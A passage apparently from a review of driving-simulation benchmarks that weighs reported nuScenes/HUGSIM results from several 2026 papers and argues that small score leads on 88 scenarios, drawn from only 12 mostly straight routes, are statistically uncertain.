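nuScenes also serves as a small test bench during development. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) uses HUGSIM's nuScenes scenes to find out which parts of its method matter, and tests the whole method on more of HUGSIM and on AlpaSim. *TerraTransfer* (2026) reports an HD-Score of 0.490 on 88 nuScenes scenarios, 0.130 above LTF and 0.038 above the best published version of that other method.

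The smaller of those two leads is hard to trust. *VLG-Drive* (2026) reports a lead of 4.7 points out of 100 over LTF on 420 HUGSIM scenarios, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 8.4. With 88 scenarios and similar variation, the interval would be about 2.2 times as wide, or roughly 8 points either way. The actual uncertainty is larger still, because the scenarios reuse the same streets. Löwens and colleagues trace the nuScenes part of HUGSIM to only 12 routes, most of them straight. On that part, their planner scored 32.2% without current images and 36.4% with them.
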